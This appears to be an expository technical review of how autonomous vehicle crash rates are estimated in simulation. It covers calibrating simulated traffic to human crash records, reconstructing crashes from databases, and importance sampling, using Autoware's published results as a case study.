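The simulation runs on an open-source platform that Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe in *TeraSim*. Developers define each kind of risky behaviour by the condition that triggers it, the action the road user then takes, and a probability. For example, a rear-end conflict might become possible when a driver is less than 20 metres behind a vehicle travelling at least 5 metres per second slower. Developers can then adjust the probabilities until the simulated crashes match real statistics.

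Liu and colleagues make this adjustment by multiplying the probability of each type of error *i* by a scaling factor I_i. They assume that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to how often drivers make it. The simulated frequency of crash type *k* is then Σ A_ki I_i, where A_ki is the number of crashes of type *k* that error *i* causes before scaling. A program finds the factors between 0.5 and 2 that minimise the total difference between simulated and real frequencies.

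Suppose that, in simulation, overlooking the car ahead causes 0.8 rear-end crashes and 0.1 angle crashes per million miles, and overlooking crossing traffic causes 0.5 angle crashes. The real frequencies are 1.2 rear-end crashes and 0.55 angle crashes. Multiplying the crashes from overlooking the car ahead by 1.5 gives 1.2 rear-end crashes and 0.15 angle crashes. Multiplying those from overlooking crossing traffic by 0.8 adds 0.4 angle crashes, so both totals match the real frequencies.

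The proportional assumption fails when a crash requires two drivers to make a mistake at once, because doubling the probability of an error then quadruples the number of crashes. Limiting the factor to 2 keeps the program from changing a probability too much in one round when the assumption is wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore rerun the simulation after each adjustment and recalculate the factors. If each round starts from the previous round's probabilities, three rounds can change a probability eightfold, so the limits make the search more stable but don't keep the final values near the original ones.

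The simulated roads copy Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, which has a short main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Liu and colleagues found 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile in the simulation, 2% below the 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's records. The simulated crashes closely resembled Ann Arbor's in their mix of crash types and of the road layouts where they happened.

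The Michigan crash rate is a questionable target because it covers every road in the state, including freeways and quiet country roads, while the simulated site consists mostly of junctions and roundabouts with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. Vehicles meet far more crossing traffic per mile on such a site, and the crash rate can be much higher, as it is at the Ann Arbor roundabout. If a simulator matches the state average there, its human drivers may crash less often than real drivers would.

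### What a match on a tuned statistic shows

If cars in a simulator moved at random and collided once per kilometre, a conflict critic that accepted one collision in 8,300 and repaired the rest would give the simulator the same crash rate as the Ann Arbor roundabout. The match would show that the developers had calibrated the simulator correctly, but it would not be evidence that the cars drive like people. The same is true when NeuralNDE matches real crash types, because each type has its own adjustable probability.

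In the 2026 simulator, one error can contribute to several crash types and the factors are limited, so the program might not match all of the types. A close match is therefore weak evidence that the listed errors can produce a realistic mix of crashes. The total crash rate is the sum of the fitted frequencies, so matching it is not a separate test.

| Statistic | NeuralNDE (2023) | Mcity simulator (2026) |
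|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | Tuned | Tuned |
| Crash types | Tuned | Tuned |
| Severity of crashes | Compared, not tuned | No comparison |
| Road layout at the crash | One site only | Compared, not tuned |
| Near misses | Compared, not tuned | No comparison |
| Ordinary driving | Learned from the same site, then compared | No real data for traffic density, speed or delay at traffic lights |

The untuned comparisons are stronger evidence, though not all equally strong. Yan and colleagues estimated injury severity from how much each vehicle's velocity changed in the impact, and their results agreed with police reports from 2016 to 2020. Nobody had adjusted the simulator to match those reports, so the agreement suggests that simulated vehicles collide at about the right speeds. But traffic in a roundabout is slow, and almost any model with realistic speeds would produce mostly minor crashes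 there.

Near misses are a better test. Yan and colleagues compared simulated and real distributions of post-encroachment times, and of distances below 10 metres, and found close agreement in both. This shows that errors had not built up enough to distort close encounters, and that the many repaired crashes had not left an obvious excess of near misses. It does not show that the model would work elsewhere, because the network was trained on data from the same roundabout.

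The split of crashes by road layout is the only result from the 2026 simulator that was compared with real data without being tuned to match it. Tuning the crash types still partly determines this split, because most angle crashes happen where roads cross. Liu and colleagues had no real data to check the simulator's traffic density, speed or waiting times at traffic lights, and they present those results as a sign of variety.

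Researchers calibrate the simulated traffic that the new vehicle will meet to the crash rate of human drivers, which is well known because people have driven trillions of miles. They then use the simulator to estimate the crash rate of the vehicle under test, which no one tunes. Calibration can look circular because researchers turn to simulation when they have too few crashes and then feed a crash rate into the simulator. It would be circular if they were using the simulator to find out how often people crash.

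A simulator can reliably predict an autonomous vehicle's crash rate only if it is right about how human crashes happen, as well as how often. Suppose two simulators both have 3 crashes per million miles, all between two vehicles. In the first, a crash happens when one driver overlooks the other, who has no time to react. In the second, a crash happens only if both drivers overlook each other. Now replace one driver with a vehicle that never overlooks anyone. In the first simulator, the vehicle still has the crashes that other drivers cause, so its rate falls to 1.5 per million miles. In the second, it never crashes. Calibrating to crash rates and crash types cannot show which simulator is right.

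Near misses can distinguish the two simulators. In the second, the other driver responds to a single mistake by braking hard or swerving, so each crash comes with many near misses. The first has far fewer. Yan and colleagues' comparison of near misses is therefore directly relevant to whether NeuralNDE would give the right crash rate for a new vehicle. The 2026 simulator lacks such a comparison.

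Errors in the simulated background traffic matter more when a vehicle's crash rate is close to that of human drivers. Autoware crashed about a thousand times as often as human drivers in the Mcity simulator, so a tenfold error in the background traffic would not change the conclusion that it is much less safe. For a vehicle about as safe as a human driver, a twofold error would determine whether it appeared safer or less safe.

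Developers could also test whether a simulator predicts crash rates it wasn't calibrated to match. They could calibrate it with the first three years of a junction's crash records and compare its crash rate with the records for the next three, or calibrate it at one roundabout and predict the rate at another. The first test would be easy to pass if the junction's crash rate hardly changes from year to year. Predicting the rate at another roundabout would be much more informative, because the different layout and traffic volume would change the real rate while the probabilities of human error stayed the same.

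### Rebuilding rear-end crashes from records

The second remedy starts with real crashes and varies them. Its main difficulty is that crash investigators mostly study serious crashes. The Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), a US database, covers crashes after which at least one light vehicle was towed. The German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) covers crashes with injuries. SHRP2 recorded every contact, however slight, involving its roughly 3,300 cars, but it contains few severe crashes.

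Wu (2024) notes in *Generation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range* that simulators trained on ordinary driving tend to err toward minor crashes, while those based on crash investigations tend to err toward severe ones. Wu cites work by Olleja and colleagues, who generated crashes from normal driving and from near-crashes and found that these simulated crashes differed substantially from those in crash databases.

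*Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range* (Wu, Flannagan and colleagues, 2024) combined the three sources for rear-end crashes. No single source had everything the team needed. For example, only 113 of the 1,125 rear-end crashes in CISS had data from the on-board recorders of both cars. The team used 408 CISS records and 116 SHRP2 records of the striking car, and 861 German reconstructions and 37 SHRP2 crashes that described both cars.

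Researchers weighted the records to correct for the missing minor crashes. Suppose a database has 10 minor and 90 severe crashes, but a complete record of contacts shows that 80% are minor. Each minor crash then gets a weight of 8 and each severe one a weight of about 0.22. If a new braking system prevents half of the minor crashes and 90% of the severe ones, the estimated share of crashes prevented is 86% without the weights and 58% with them.

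Wu and colleagues measured severity by delta-v, the change in a car's velocity during the impact, and took its true distribution mainly from SHRP2. They drew points from that distribution and divided the weight of each among the most similar recorded crashes. Ordinary weighting sorts records into bands and fails if a band is empty. Of the 524 records of striking cars, 324 received some weight.

Weighting also reduced an artefact of the reconstructions. In 15% of the combined records of both cars, the following car's initial speed was exactly 50 km/h, probably because investigators without better evidence had assumed that the driver was driving at the speed limit. With weighting, the correlation between the two cars' initial speeds rose from 0.53 to 0.78.

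The team described each crash with twelve numbers. Six define the speed of the car in front over the last five seconds as up to three straight lines. The others include the initial distance, the following car's speed and hardest braking, and how long its driver keeps looking away from the road after the situation becomes urgent. A model of the following driver uses these numbers to simulate how the car moves. It accelerates the car according to a standard car-following formula, and brakes when the car ahead has grown in the driver's view faster than expected for long enough. In 9.2% of the weighted crashes, both cars were stationary until the one behind drove into the one in front, as if the driver had not seen it. The model also includes this case.

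Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of starting conditions from distributions fitted to the weighted data, then simulated combinations of these with 10,000 generated speed profiles for the car in front. Because the recorded data cover the five seconds before impact, they kept only runs that ended in a crash within 0.2 seconds of the five-second mark. They weighted the resulting 5,000 crashes again to match the distributions they had started from.

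They then ran 61 statistical comparisons between the synthetic crashes and those distributions. Two showed significant differences at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance. But most of the comparisons involved quantities that the second weighting had adjusted, so agreement was expected. One of the two differences was also too large to be due to chance. Among crashes in which both cars began at rest, about 16% of the total, the cumulative distributions of the initial distance differed by as much as 50 percentage points. Wu and colleagues traced this to the car-following formula, which cannot reproduce the aggressive acceleration of some real drivers and so rarely produced a crash from a short distance.

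The synthetic crashes' delta-v is a better test, because it depends on how the simulated driver behaved in the last seconds. Its distribution did not differ significantly from that of the 130 real crashes. But the largest gap between the two distributions was 12 percentage points, and a significance test with so few real crashes could easily miss a difference of that size. Showing that two distributions agree requires a test that sets the largest acceptable difference in advance. The synthetic crashes also reach a delta-v of 13.8 metres per second, while the most severe crash in SHRP2 reached 7.4, so the frequency of the worst crashes depends mostly on the weighting and the fitted curves.

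Wu and colleagues' simulated crashes show what rear-end crashes look like but not how often they happen, so an analyst has to supply the rate. Rear-end crashes made up 27.8% of all reported US crashes in 2020. Multiplying the Michigan crash rate by that share gives about 0.83 rear-end crashes per million miles. If the vehicle under test replaced the following driver and still crashed in 10% of the weighted cases, its estimated rate would be 0.083 per million miles.

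This calculation can only show which human crashes the vehicle would avoid, because every starting situation in the set led a human driver to crash. If the vehicle's software sometimes fails to brake for a stopped car on a clear day, most of those failures would occur in situations that human drivers handle safely, which the set excludes. Simulated traffic includes such situations, whether or not it has been calibrated.

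### Steering generated traffic towards recorded crashes

Two more recent systems use crash records to guide a generative model. One is CRAG, the generator in *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025). At an intersection, it produced more collisions than its baseline in all three collision categories its developers examined. In one example, it changed a background vehicle's planned path over 30 optimisation steps until the vehicle drifted into the side of the vehicle under test. The developers also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the generated behaviour with real risky driving. CRAG deliberately makes danger more frequent, so it cannot provide a crash rate.

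CrashSim (2026) uses crash records in more detail. Its developers started with nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 urban driving scenes of 20 seconds each. They used reconstructed SHRP2 crashes as examples of how crashes develop, and took the frequency of each crash type from NHTSA statistics.

For each scene, a model that handles images and text receives an overhead picture, a written description and the real crash-type statistics. It picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash and a manoeuvre for it. The program then searches its library for a real crash with a similar type, context and pattern of motion. It adapts that crash's relative motion and timing to the new scene and uses them to steer a diffusion model trained on ordinary driving. A small library of real crashes can guide thousands of generated ones this way.

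*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* compares CrashSim with Strive and LD-scene, two generators that mainly aim to produce collisions. CrashSim's vehicles brake harder as a crash approaches, as real drivers do. In the other two systems, the vehicles mostly kept accelerating into the vehicle under test. Such a test would be unfair to any driver, because crashes on real roads are prevented partly by the other person trying to avoid them.

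The developers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Drivers in the real crashes spent 32% of the sequence in an emergency response, such as braking. Simulated drivers spent 22% with the full system and 12% without the library of real crashes. The library therefore closes half the gap, but simulated drivers still spend too little time trying to avoid the crash.

The comparison of crash types is harder to interpret because the component of CrashSim that reads the scene receives the real crash-type statistics as an input. The match with real crashes is therefore partly built in, as it is in NeuralNDE. The total variation distance is the share of crashes that would have to change category for two distributions to match. Across five broad categories, it was 0.093 for CrashSim and 0.281 without that component. The remaining differences come from the starting data. CrashSim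 generates too many lane-change crashes because nuScenes has many scenes with vehicles side by side.

CrashSim's developers ran five driving programs on nuCrash, a set of crashes and near-crashes they had generated with the system. The programs' normalised scores differed by at most 0.08 on the original scenes and by up to 0.58 on nuCrash, so nuCrash makes it much easier to tell which programs handle danger worse. It can't be used to estimate how often any of them would crash on the road, because nobody knows how many miles of real driving each generated scene represents. The developers list making the surrounding traffic more reactive as future work.

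An analyst could combine the results with crash rates for each type, as with Wu and colleagues' rear-end crashes. If human drivers have 0.3 lane-change crashes per million miles and a program crashes in a fifth of the lane-change scenes, its estimated rate is 0.06 per million miles. This calculation works only if the scenes of each type are as dangerous, on average, as real crashes of that type. CrashSim matches some features of real crashes, such as braking and the point of impact, but its simulated drivers respond more weakly in emergencies, which suggests that its scenes may be harder to escape.

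### Minor crashes missing from the records

The National Safety Council estimates that police record fewer than half of all US crashes. Many of the unrecorded ones are minor. A simulator counts a crash whenever two vehicles overlap, including scrapes that nobody would report, so its crash counts can't be compared directly with police records.

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles, and police records include only the more serious half. A simulator produces the right mix of serious and minor crashes but too many of both. Its developers reject simulated crashes until the rate matches the police figure of 3 per million miles. Half of the remaining crashes are minor, so the simulator produces only 1.5 serious crashes per million miles instead of 3. A vehicle tested in this traffic would face half the risk of a serious crash that it would face on the road.

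Comparing severity can reveal this. In the example, half of the simulated crashes would be milder than those in the police reports. NeuralNDE's crashes were about as severe as those police had recorded, which suggests that its traffic lacks the unreported scrapes and that its rate of more serious crashes is about right. The match also means that the simulator cannot be used to estimate how often a vehicle has minor collisions.

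Under-reporting also affects the comparison between the vehicle under test and human drivers. Liu and colleagues include collisions at speed differences below 5 miles per hour in Autoware's crash rate, many of which a human driver might never report. If police record half of all human crashes, a vehicle as safe as a human would appear twice as dangerous in such a comparison. This error is trivial for Autoware, whose crash rate differs from the human rate a thousandfold. For a vehicle close to human performance, an analyst would need to count only simulated crashes severe enough to be reported to the police, or use a human rate that includes unreported crashes.

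SHRP2's crash rate includes unreported crashes, because its instruments recorded contacts whether or not anyone reported them. Wu and colleagues rely on it for this reason, and their weighted data contain more low-speed and low-severity crashes than the raw records. But SHRP2 covered volunteers in six parts of the United States between 2010 and 2013. Also, a delta-v calculated from speeds recorded ten times a second tends to be too low, since the struck car's peak speed may fall between two readings. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why their reference data contain more very mild crashes than their simulation. If they are right, some of the difference between synthetic and real crashes comes from measurement error in the real data.

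## Oversampling dangerous events and correcting for it

A simulator calibrated to real crash records produces crashes as rarely as real driving does, so measuring a human-level crash rate with a standard error of 10% would take about 33 million simulated miles. Detailed simulation is too slow for that. Liu and colleagues needed 936 hours on cloud servers to send Autoware around a small simulated test site about 3,500 times. Researchers therefore often use importance sampling, which means drawing dangerous events more often than they occur in real driving and giving each one less weight to correct for the oversampling.

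### How weights correct the count

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the crash rate μ as the probability that a rollout drawn from the base distribution *p* ends in a crash. The simplest estimate of μ is the fraction of *n* rollouts that end in a crash. Its standard error relative to μ is √((1 − μ)/(*n*μ)). When μ is small, this is about 1/√(*n*μ), where *n*μ is the expected number of crashes. A relative standard error of ε therefore takes about 1/(με²) rollouts. If one rollout in a million ends in a crash, a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million rollouts.

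Now let researchers draw rollouts from another distribution, *q*, in which crashes are more common. Write 1(*x*) for a number that is 1 if rollout *x* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Then

μ = Σ *p*(*x*) · 1(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · 1(*x*).

The last expression is an average over rollouts drawn from *q*, in which each crash counts as *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. A crash that is a thousand times more likely under *q* than under *p* counts as a thousandth of a crash. The equation holds for any *q* that gives nonzero probability to every crash that is possible under *p*.

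The vehicle's software does not affect the weights, because it responds to a given situation in the same way whichever distribution the situation came from, so testers can treat the software as a black box. But they need the traffic model's probability for every move, which rules out models such as GANs that do not provide one.

For example, suppose that an encounter with another car is a cut-in with probability 10⁻⁴, that one cut-in in 100 ends in a crash, and that only cut-ins cause crashes. The crash probability is then 10⁻⁶ per encounter. If a tester makes half of the simulated encounters cut-ins, each cut-in gets a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. In 20,000 runs there are about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimated crash probability is 100 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate, because the estimate rests on about 100 crashes. Plain counting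 would take about 100 million runs to reach the same precision.

| Share of runs that are cut-ins | Weight of each cut-in | Runs needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (the base distribution) | 1 | 100 million |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 20,000 |
| 100% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

Simulating nothing but cut-ins saves only another 10,000 runs, and the tester gives up any chance of seeing a crash of a different kind.

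The best possible sampler would draw only rollouts that end in a crash, in proportion to their base probabilities. Every weight would then equal μ, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this sampler, because its formula contains μ, the number the tester wants to know, so practical methods are designed to approximate it.

### What "unbiased" means

Importance sampling is unbiased only relative to the base distribution. Averaged over many repetitions, its estimate equals the crash rate that plain counting would give in the same simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in three times as often as in the base distribution, the true crash probability in the example is 3 × 10⁻⁶, but the estimate is still 10⁻⁶, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. More runs would narrow the interval but would not correct the estimate.

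This kind of mistake is easy to correct once someone discovers it. If new recordings show that the probability of a cut-in is 3 × 10⁻⁴, the weight of each simulated cut-in becomes 6 × 10⁻⁴ and the estimate becomes 3 × 10⁻⁶, with no new runs. It is harder to correct for an event that the base distribution leaves out. Its base probability is zero, so its weight is also zero, and a crash that follows from it adds nothing to the estimate however often the tester simulates it.

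### Learning what to oversample

In the example, the tester knew that cut-ins were the danger, but in realistic traffic researchers have to find out which combinations of positions, speeds and driving styles lead to crashes. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues had a program learn these combinations for a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The vehicle under test shared the road with five background vehicles, and the simulator could supply it with camera images and lidar readings.

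The group trained several adversarial imitation models on recorded traffic from the same road and used the differences between them to define a range of human driving styles. For each rollout, they sampled the vehicles' starting positions, headings and speeds, along with 404 neural-network parameters that set how the background vehicles drove. They called a rollout dangerous if the autonomous vehicle's lowest time to collision (TTC) fell below a threshold.

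They used the cross-entropy method, which improves a sampler in rounds:

1. The program draws 5,000 rollouts from the current sampler.
2. It takes the most dangerous 1% and uses their TTC as a temporary threshold. At first this threshold is much milder than the real one.
3. It weights each of these rollouts by its base probability divided by its probability under the current sampler.
4. It refits the sampler to the weighted rollouts, blending the result with the previous version.
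5. It repeats this for 100 rounds and keeps the sampler that found the most dangerous rollouts.

The temporary threshold lets the program start learning. If it learned only from events below the real threshold, it might find none in its first 5,000 rollouts. Learning from the worst 1% shifts the sampler towards dangerous events, so the worst 1% of the next round is more dangerous. The method is named after cross-entropy, the measure of how far the sampler is from the ideal one, which the refitting minimises.

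The learned sampler boxed in the vehicle under test with other cars and made the cars behind it 20% faster. It produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous rollouts as plain sampling for a driving program that relied mainly on lidar, and up to 18 times as many for one that drove from camera images. For the lidar program, it also reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16.

These gains don't account for the rollouts used for learning. For this program, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts, or 500,000 in total, before the 100,000 that produced the estimate. At the strictest threshold, a TTC of 0.14 seconds, the final estimate was 19.8 dangerous events per million rollouts, with a standard error of 8.9. Using all 600,000 rollouts for plain counting would have given a standard error of about 4.5. The method would be more efficient than plain counting for rarer events, since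 the number of rollouts plain counting needs grows in proportion to rarity, but an event that happens a dozen times per million rollouts was not rare enough. For the camera-based program, which took about 15 times as long to simulate, the group cut the learning to 20,000 rollouts.

### Exploding weights

O'Kelly and colleagues kept the sampler close to the base distribution. For example, it could shift the mean of each of the 404 network parameters by at most 0.01. They did this partly to keep the simulated drivers realistic, and partly because the weights become unstable when a sampler changes many variables at once.

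A rollout's weight is the product of one factor for each random draw in it. Suppose a rollout has 500 normally distributed draws that don't affect whether a crash happens, and the sampler shifts each one by 0.1 standard deviations. Each shift multiplies the mean square of the weights by e^(0.1²), or about 1.01. Over 500 draws, that becomes e⁵, or about 148, so the tester needs roughly 148 times as many runs for the same precision. With shifts of 0.2 standard deviations, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million.

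In the second case, half of all rollouts have their weights multiplied by less than 0.00005, and a few have theirs multiplied by very large numbers. The average is correct only because of those few. A sample of ordinary size usually contains none of them, so the estimate is usually much too low.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that the efficiency of importance sampling falls exponentially with the number of variables. Plain sampling does not have this weakness, since its error depends on the number of crashes, not the number of variables. They combine the two, using importance sampling for the few variables that cause crashes and plain sampling for the rest. Each plainly sampled variable contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight.

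The approach requires crashes to depend on only a few variables. Feng and colleagues support this with US records from 2018, in which crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries. In their simulated highway, background vehicles therefore drive naturally most of the time, but at selected moments the program picks the one most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. This reduced the testing needed by several orders of magnitude compared with simply counting crashes in the same traffic.

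The base distribution came from highway driving recorded by instrumented cars in Michigan. Once a second, each simulated vehicle picks one of 33 actions (a lane change to either side, or one of 31 accelerations) at the frequencies found in the recordings. The accelerations range from 2 to −4 metres per second squared. Tyres on dry asphalt allow braking at about 10 metres per second squared, so no simulated driver can make an emergency stop, whichever sampler is used.

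### Training the background drivers

To decide when a background driver should do something dangerous, the program has to predict which manoeuvres could lead to a crash several seconds later. Feng and colleagues trained it to make these predictions with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The training ran into the problem that Liu and Feng described, because nearly all driving moments provide no information about crashes.

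In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, much of the same group dropped the uninformative moments and trained the networks that choose the background vehicles' manoeuvres only on safety-critical data, according to Michigan Engineering (2023). Sun and colleagues put the speed-up at between 1,000 and 100,000 times. For a vehicle that crashes as often as a human driver, that would reduce 33 million simulated miles to between 330 and 33,000.

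*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) combines reinforcement learning with the cross-entropy method so that the sampler can choose each action based on what has happened so far, instead of fixing everything at the start of the rollout.

### Weights that build up step by step

Liu and colleagues estimated Autoware's crash rate with their Driving Intelligence Test, which uses the simulator whose drivers sometimes ignore a neighbouring vehicle. At each step, they score every possible action of every background vehicle by multiplying the action's probability in the base distribution by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the vehicle under test. The program changes the behaviour of only the background vehicle whose actions have the highest total score, and the others drive naturally. If no vehicle scores above zero, they all drive naturally at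 that step.

The formula Liu and colleagues give for the changed behaviour cannot be a probability distribution as printed, because its values add up to 3,000 instead of 1. An earlier version of the paper, from May 2025, describes the procedure more fully. In that version, they multiply the base probability of each predicted type of collision by 3,000, up to a maximum of 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. Most collisions happen at intersections, and the separate caps keep the collision types balanced.

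The weight of a lap is the product of *P*/*q* over all its steps, where *P* is the base probability of what the chosen vehicle did and *q* is the changed probability of that action. If a driver has a base probability of 10⁻⁶ of ignoring the vehicle under test at some step, the program raises that probability to 0.003. If the driver then ignores the vehicle, the lap's weight is divided by 3,000. Otherwise, the weight rises by 0.3%.

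A crash may require two rare events. Sun and colleagues describe a simulated crash in which a car cut in front of Autoware, which braked to a stop and then pulled away so slowly that an inattentive driver hit it from behind. If the cut-in and the inattention each had a base probability of 10⁻⁶, plain simulation would almost never produce this sequence. Raising both probabilities to 0.003 would make it nine million times more likely, so the crash would count as one nine-millionth of a crash in the estimate.

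Weights can still grow very large in this scheme. Suppose a driver at an intersection has a 10⁻⁴ probability of making a dangerous move at each step, and the program raises it to the cap of 0.1. Each step without a dangerous move multiplies the weight by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, so after 50 such steps the weight is about 193. A crash at the next step then counts 193 times as much as the same crash at the first step. Only about one lap in 190 gets that far without a dangerous move, so a few crashes late in a lap can dominate the estimate. With a lower cap of 0.01, the weight after 50 steps would be only about 1.6.

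### Failures that the sampler misses

An estimate can also be too low because the sampler misses a type of crash. Suppose the vehicle in the first example crashes in cut-ins with probability 10⁻⁶ per encounter, and also crashes into stopped lorries with the same probability. The true rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶. The tester, who does not know about the lorry crashes, again makes half of the 20,000 runs cut-ins and draws the rest from ordinary encounters. The chance that at least one run contains a lorry crash is about 1%.

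In 99 tests out of 100, the tester therefore reports a crash rate of 10⁻⁶, half the true rate, with a standard error of 10%. In the remaining test, a single lorry crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁴, which is 50 times too high. The method is unbiased because these outcomes average out to the true rate, but testers don't repeat the test a hundred times. A tester who sees no lorry crash also has no warning that the estimate is too low, because the standard error is calculated only from the crashes in the sample.

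Importance sampling may have slightly underestimated the rate of dangerous events in the results of O'Kelly and colleagues. For a time to collision below 0.19 seconds, plain counting over 1.3 million rollouts gave 1.33 dangerous events per thousand, with a standard error of 0.03. Importance sampling gave 1.08, with a standard error of 0.10, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. The importance sampling estimate was also lower at two of the other three thresholds. Chance could explain this pattern, because the estimates at all four thresholds came from the same rollouts.

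In tests of Autoware, the program has to predict which actions could cause a crash without knowing how Autoware will react, so Liu and colleagues use a model of human drivers as a stand-in. If a situation is harmless for a human driver but Autoware handles it badly, the program classifies it as safe and leaves the traffic alone, so such crashes occur only at their natural rate. This matters because, in a study the same group cites, more than 90% of autonomous vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Feng and colleagues suggest building the stand-in from tests of earlier versions of the same vehicle, which would help with known weaknesses but not with new ones.

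Better predictions of danger would make the sampler less likely to miss a dangerous event. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing predictors either raise too many false alarms or overlook dangerous events. Their predictor first filters out the obviously harmless moments, then trains a classifier on the rest. It did better than the usual methods where harmless moments outnumbered dangerous ones by more than 10,000 to one. They tested it on a simulated lunar lander and a walking robot, so it is not yet clear how well it would work in traffic.

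### Upper bounds

Some researchers report an upper bound on the crash rate instead of a single estimate. The simplest bound uses only the ordinary encounters. In the lorry example, the tester saw about 10,000 of these without a crash, so by the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 end in a crash. This bound is valid, but it is 300 times the reported estimate.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* describes a tighter bound, which assumes that danger only rises or only falls as each variable increases. If the vehicle avoided a crash when a car cut in 10 metres ahead and 5 metres per second slower, it should also avoid one when the gap is longer and the speed difference smaller. The method trains a neural network on a first set of tests and sets its threshold so that it treats every case as dangerous unless a harder case has ended safely. The total probability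 of the cases treated as dangerous is an upper bound on the crash rate.

The assumption is reasonable for a vehicle that runs out of braking distance, but it can fail for software with a bug. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, Autoware froze in a roundabout only when another car entered at a particular position relative to it, and it handled cars on either side of that position. If a bug of this kind caused crashes, the bound could be lower than the true rate.

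An upper bound is also of little use for choosing between two vehicles of similar safety, because the one with the lower bound may not have the lower crash rate. The paper therefore proposes a less conservative estimator, which uses the same network but treats its prediction of the dangerous region as accurate. It finds the most likely points in that region and draws samples around each, weighted in the usual way. The method reached a 10% error with 43 times fewer samples than plain counting in one test, and was over 600 times as efficient when estimating how often a classifier misreads traffic signs. However, if the first set of tests contains no example of some failure, the network cannot learn to predict it, and the estimate is again too low.

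### Two estimates for Autoware

The same research group has published two crash rates for Autoware. The first appeared in March 2025.

| | March 2025 | May 2025, repeated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware, crashes per mile | 4.16 × 10⁻³ | 3.01 × 10⁻³ |
| Human drivers, crashes per mile | 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ratio | about 2,200 | about 1,000 |
| Simulated laps | about 6,000 | about 3,500 |
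| Computing time | 936 hours | 936 hours |

More than half of the fall in the ratio comes from the rise in the human rate. The later human rate is Michigan's, but Sun and colleagues did not say where the earlier one came from. The rise does not explain why Autoware's rate fell. If the group had recalibrated the simulator to the higher human rate, the simulated drivers would have become more careless, and Autoware would probably have crashed more often.

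The identical computing time suggests that both papers draw on the same runs and that the later one leaves some out. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues wrote that they excluded laps in which the simulation or the vehicle behaved abnormally, for example when Autoware got stuck. None of the papers says that this explains the change. If it does, and if laps covered similar distances, the excluded laps had about 5.8 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, nearly twice the rate of the remaining laps. A higher rate is plausible, because a vehicle that stops in the middle of a roundabout might well be hit more often.

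Excluding laps because of what happened in them can bias the estimate, because importance sampling is proven unbiased only for the full set of runs. A vehicle that gets stuck on a real road is still exposed to traffic. Without the laps in which Autoware got stuck, the estimate covers only the remaining laps and may be lower than Autoware's overall crash rate.

The 2026 paper gives the same crash rate, number of laps and computing time as the May 2025 version, so the estimate probably dates from 2025. The group did revise a separate test in which Autoware faces 14 set situations. Autoware passed six of them in each version, but not the same six. In 2026 it avoided the cutting-in cars that it had failed to avoid in 2025, but it failed the left turn across oncoming traffic, which it had previously passed.

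Both estimates leave out perception errors. The researchers gave Autoware the true positions of the other vehicles and states of the traffic lights, so the cameras missing a pedestrian could not cause a crash. The estimates therefore measure how Autoware plans and reacts when it knows exactly what is around it.

These doubts don't affect the conclusion that Autoware crashes far more often than people do. But because it crashes so often, Autoware is an easy test of importance sampling, which is most useful for vehicles that crash too rarely for plain counting to work.

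### Searching for crashes without estimating a rate

Many testing methods look for crashes without estimating how often they happen, which is known as falsification. A program changes the traffic to try to make the vehicle crash, and developers then study what went wrong. If 100 of 1,000 searches end in a crash, the vehicle may drive badly, or the search may be good at finding situations that hardly ever occur. Developers cannot determine which from the count alone. O'Kelly and colleagues object that falsification does not account for how likely each crash is.

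Weighting a generated scene correctly requires knowing both how likely the generator was to produce it and how likely it is to occur in ordinary traffic. Generators such as CrashSim, which deliberately produce dangerous scenes, lack one or both of these probabilities. A search that keeps adjusting a scene until it finds a crash does not draw from a fixed distribution, so the first probability is unknown. Even when the first is known, the tester still needs the second.

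Liu and colleagues' test of 14 set situations is not designed to give a crash rate. They chose 783 test cases, with more in the most dangerous conditions, and left out cases that were trivially easy or impossible to survive. A vehicle passes a situation only if it avoids a collision in every case. Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases in which someone stepped into the road away from a crossing. It would not hit 79% of such pedestrians on real roads, because most leave more room than the test cases allowed. To turn the results into a crash rate, an analyst would have to weight each case by how often drivers meet it.

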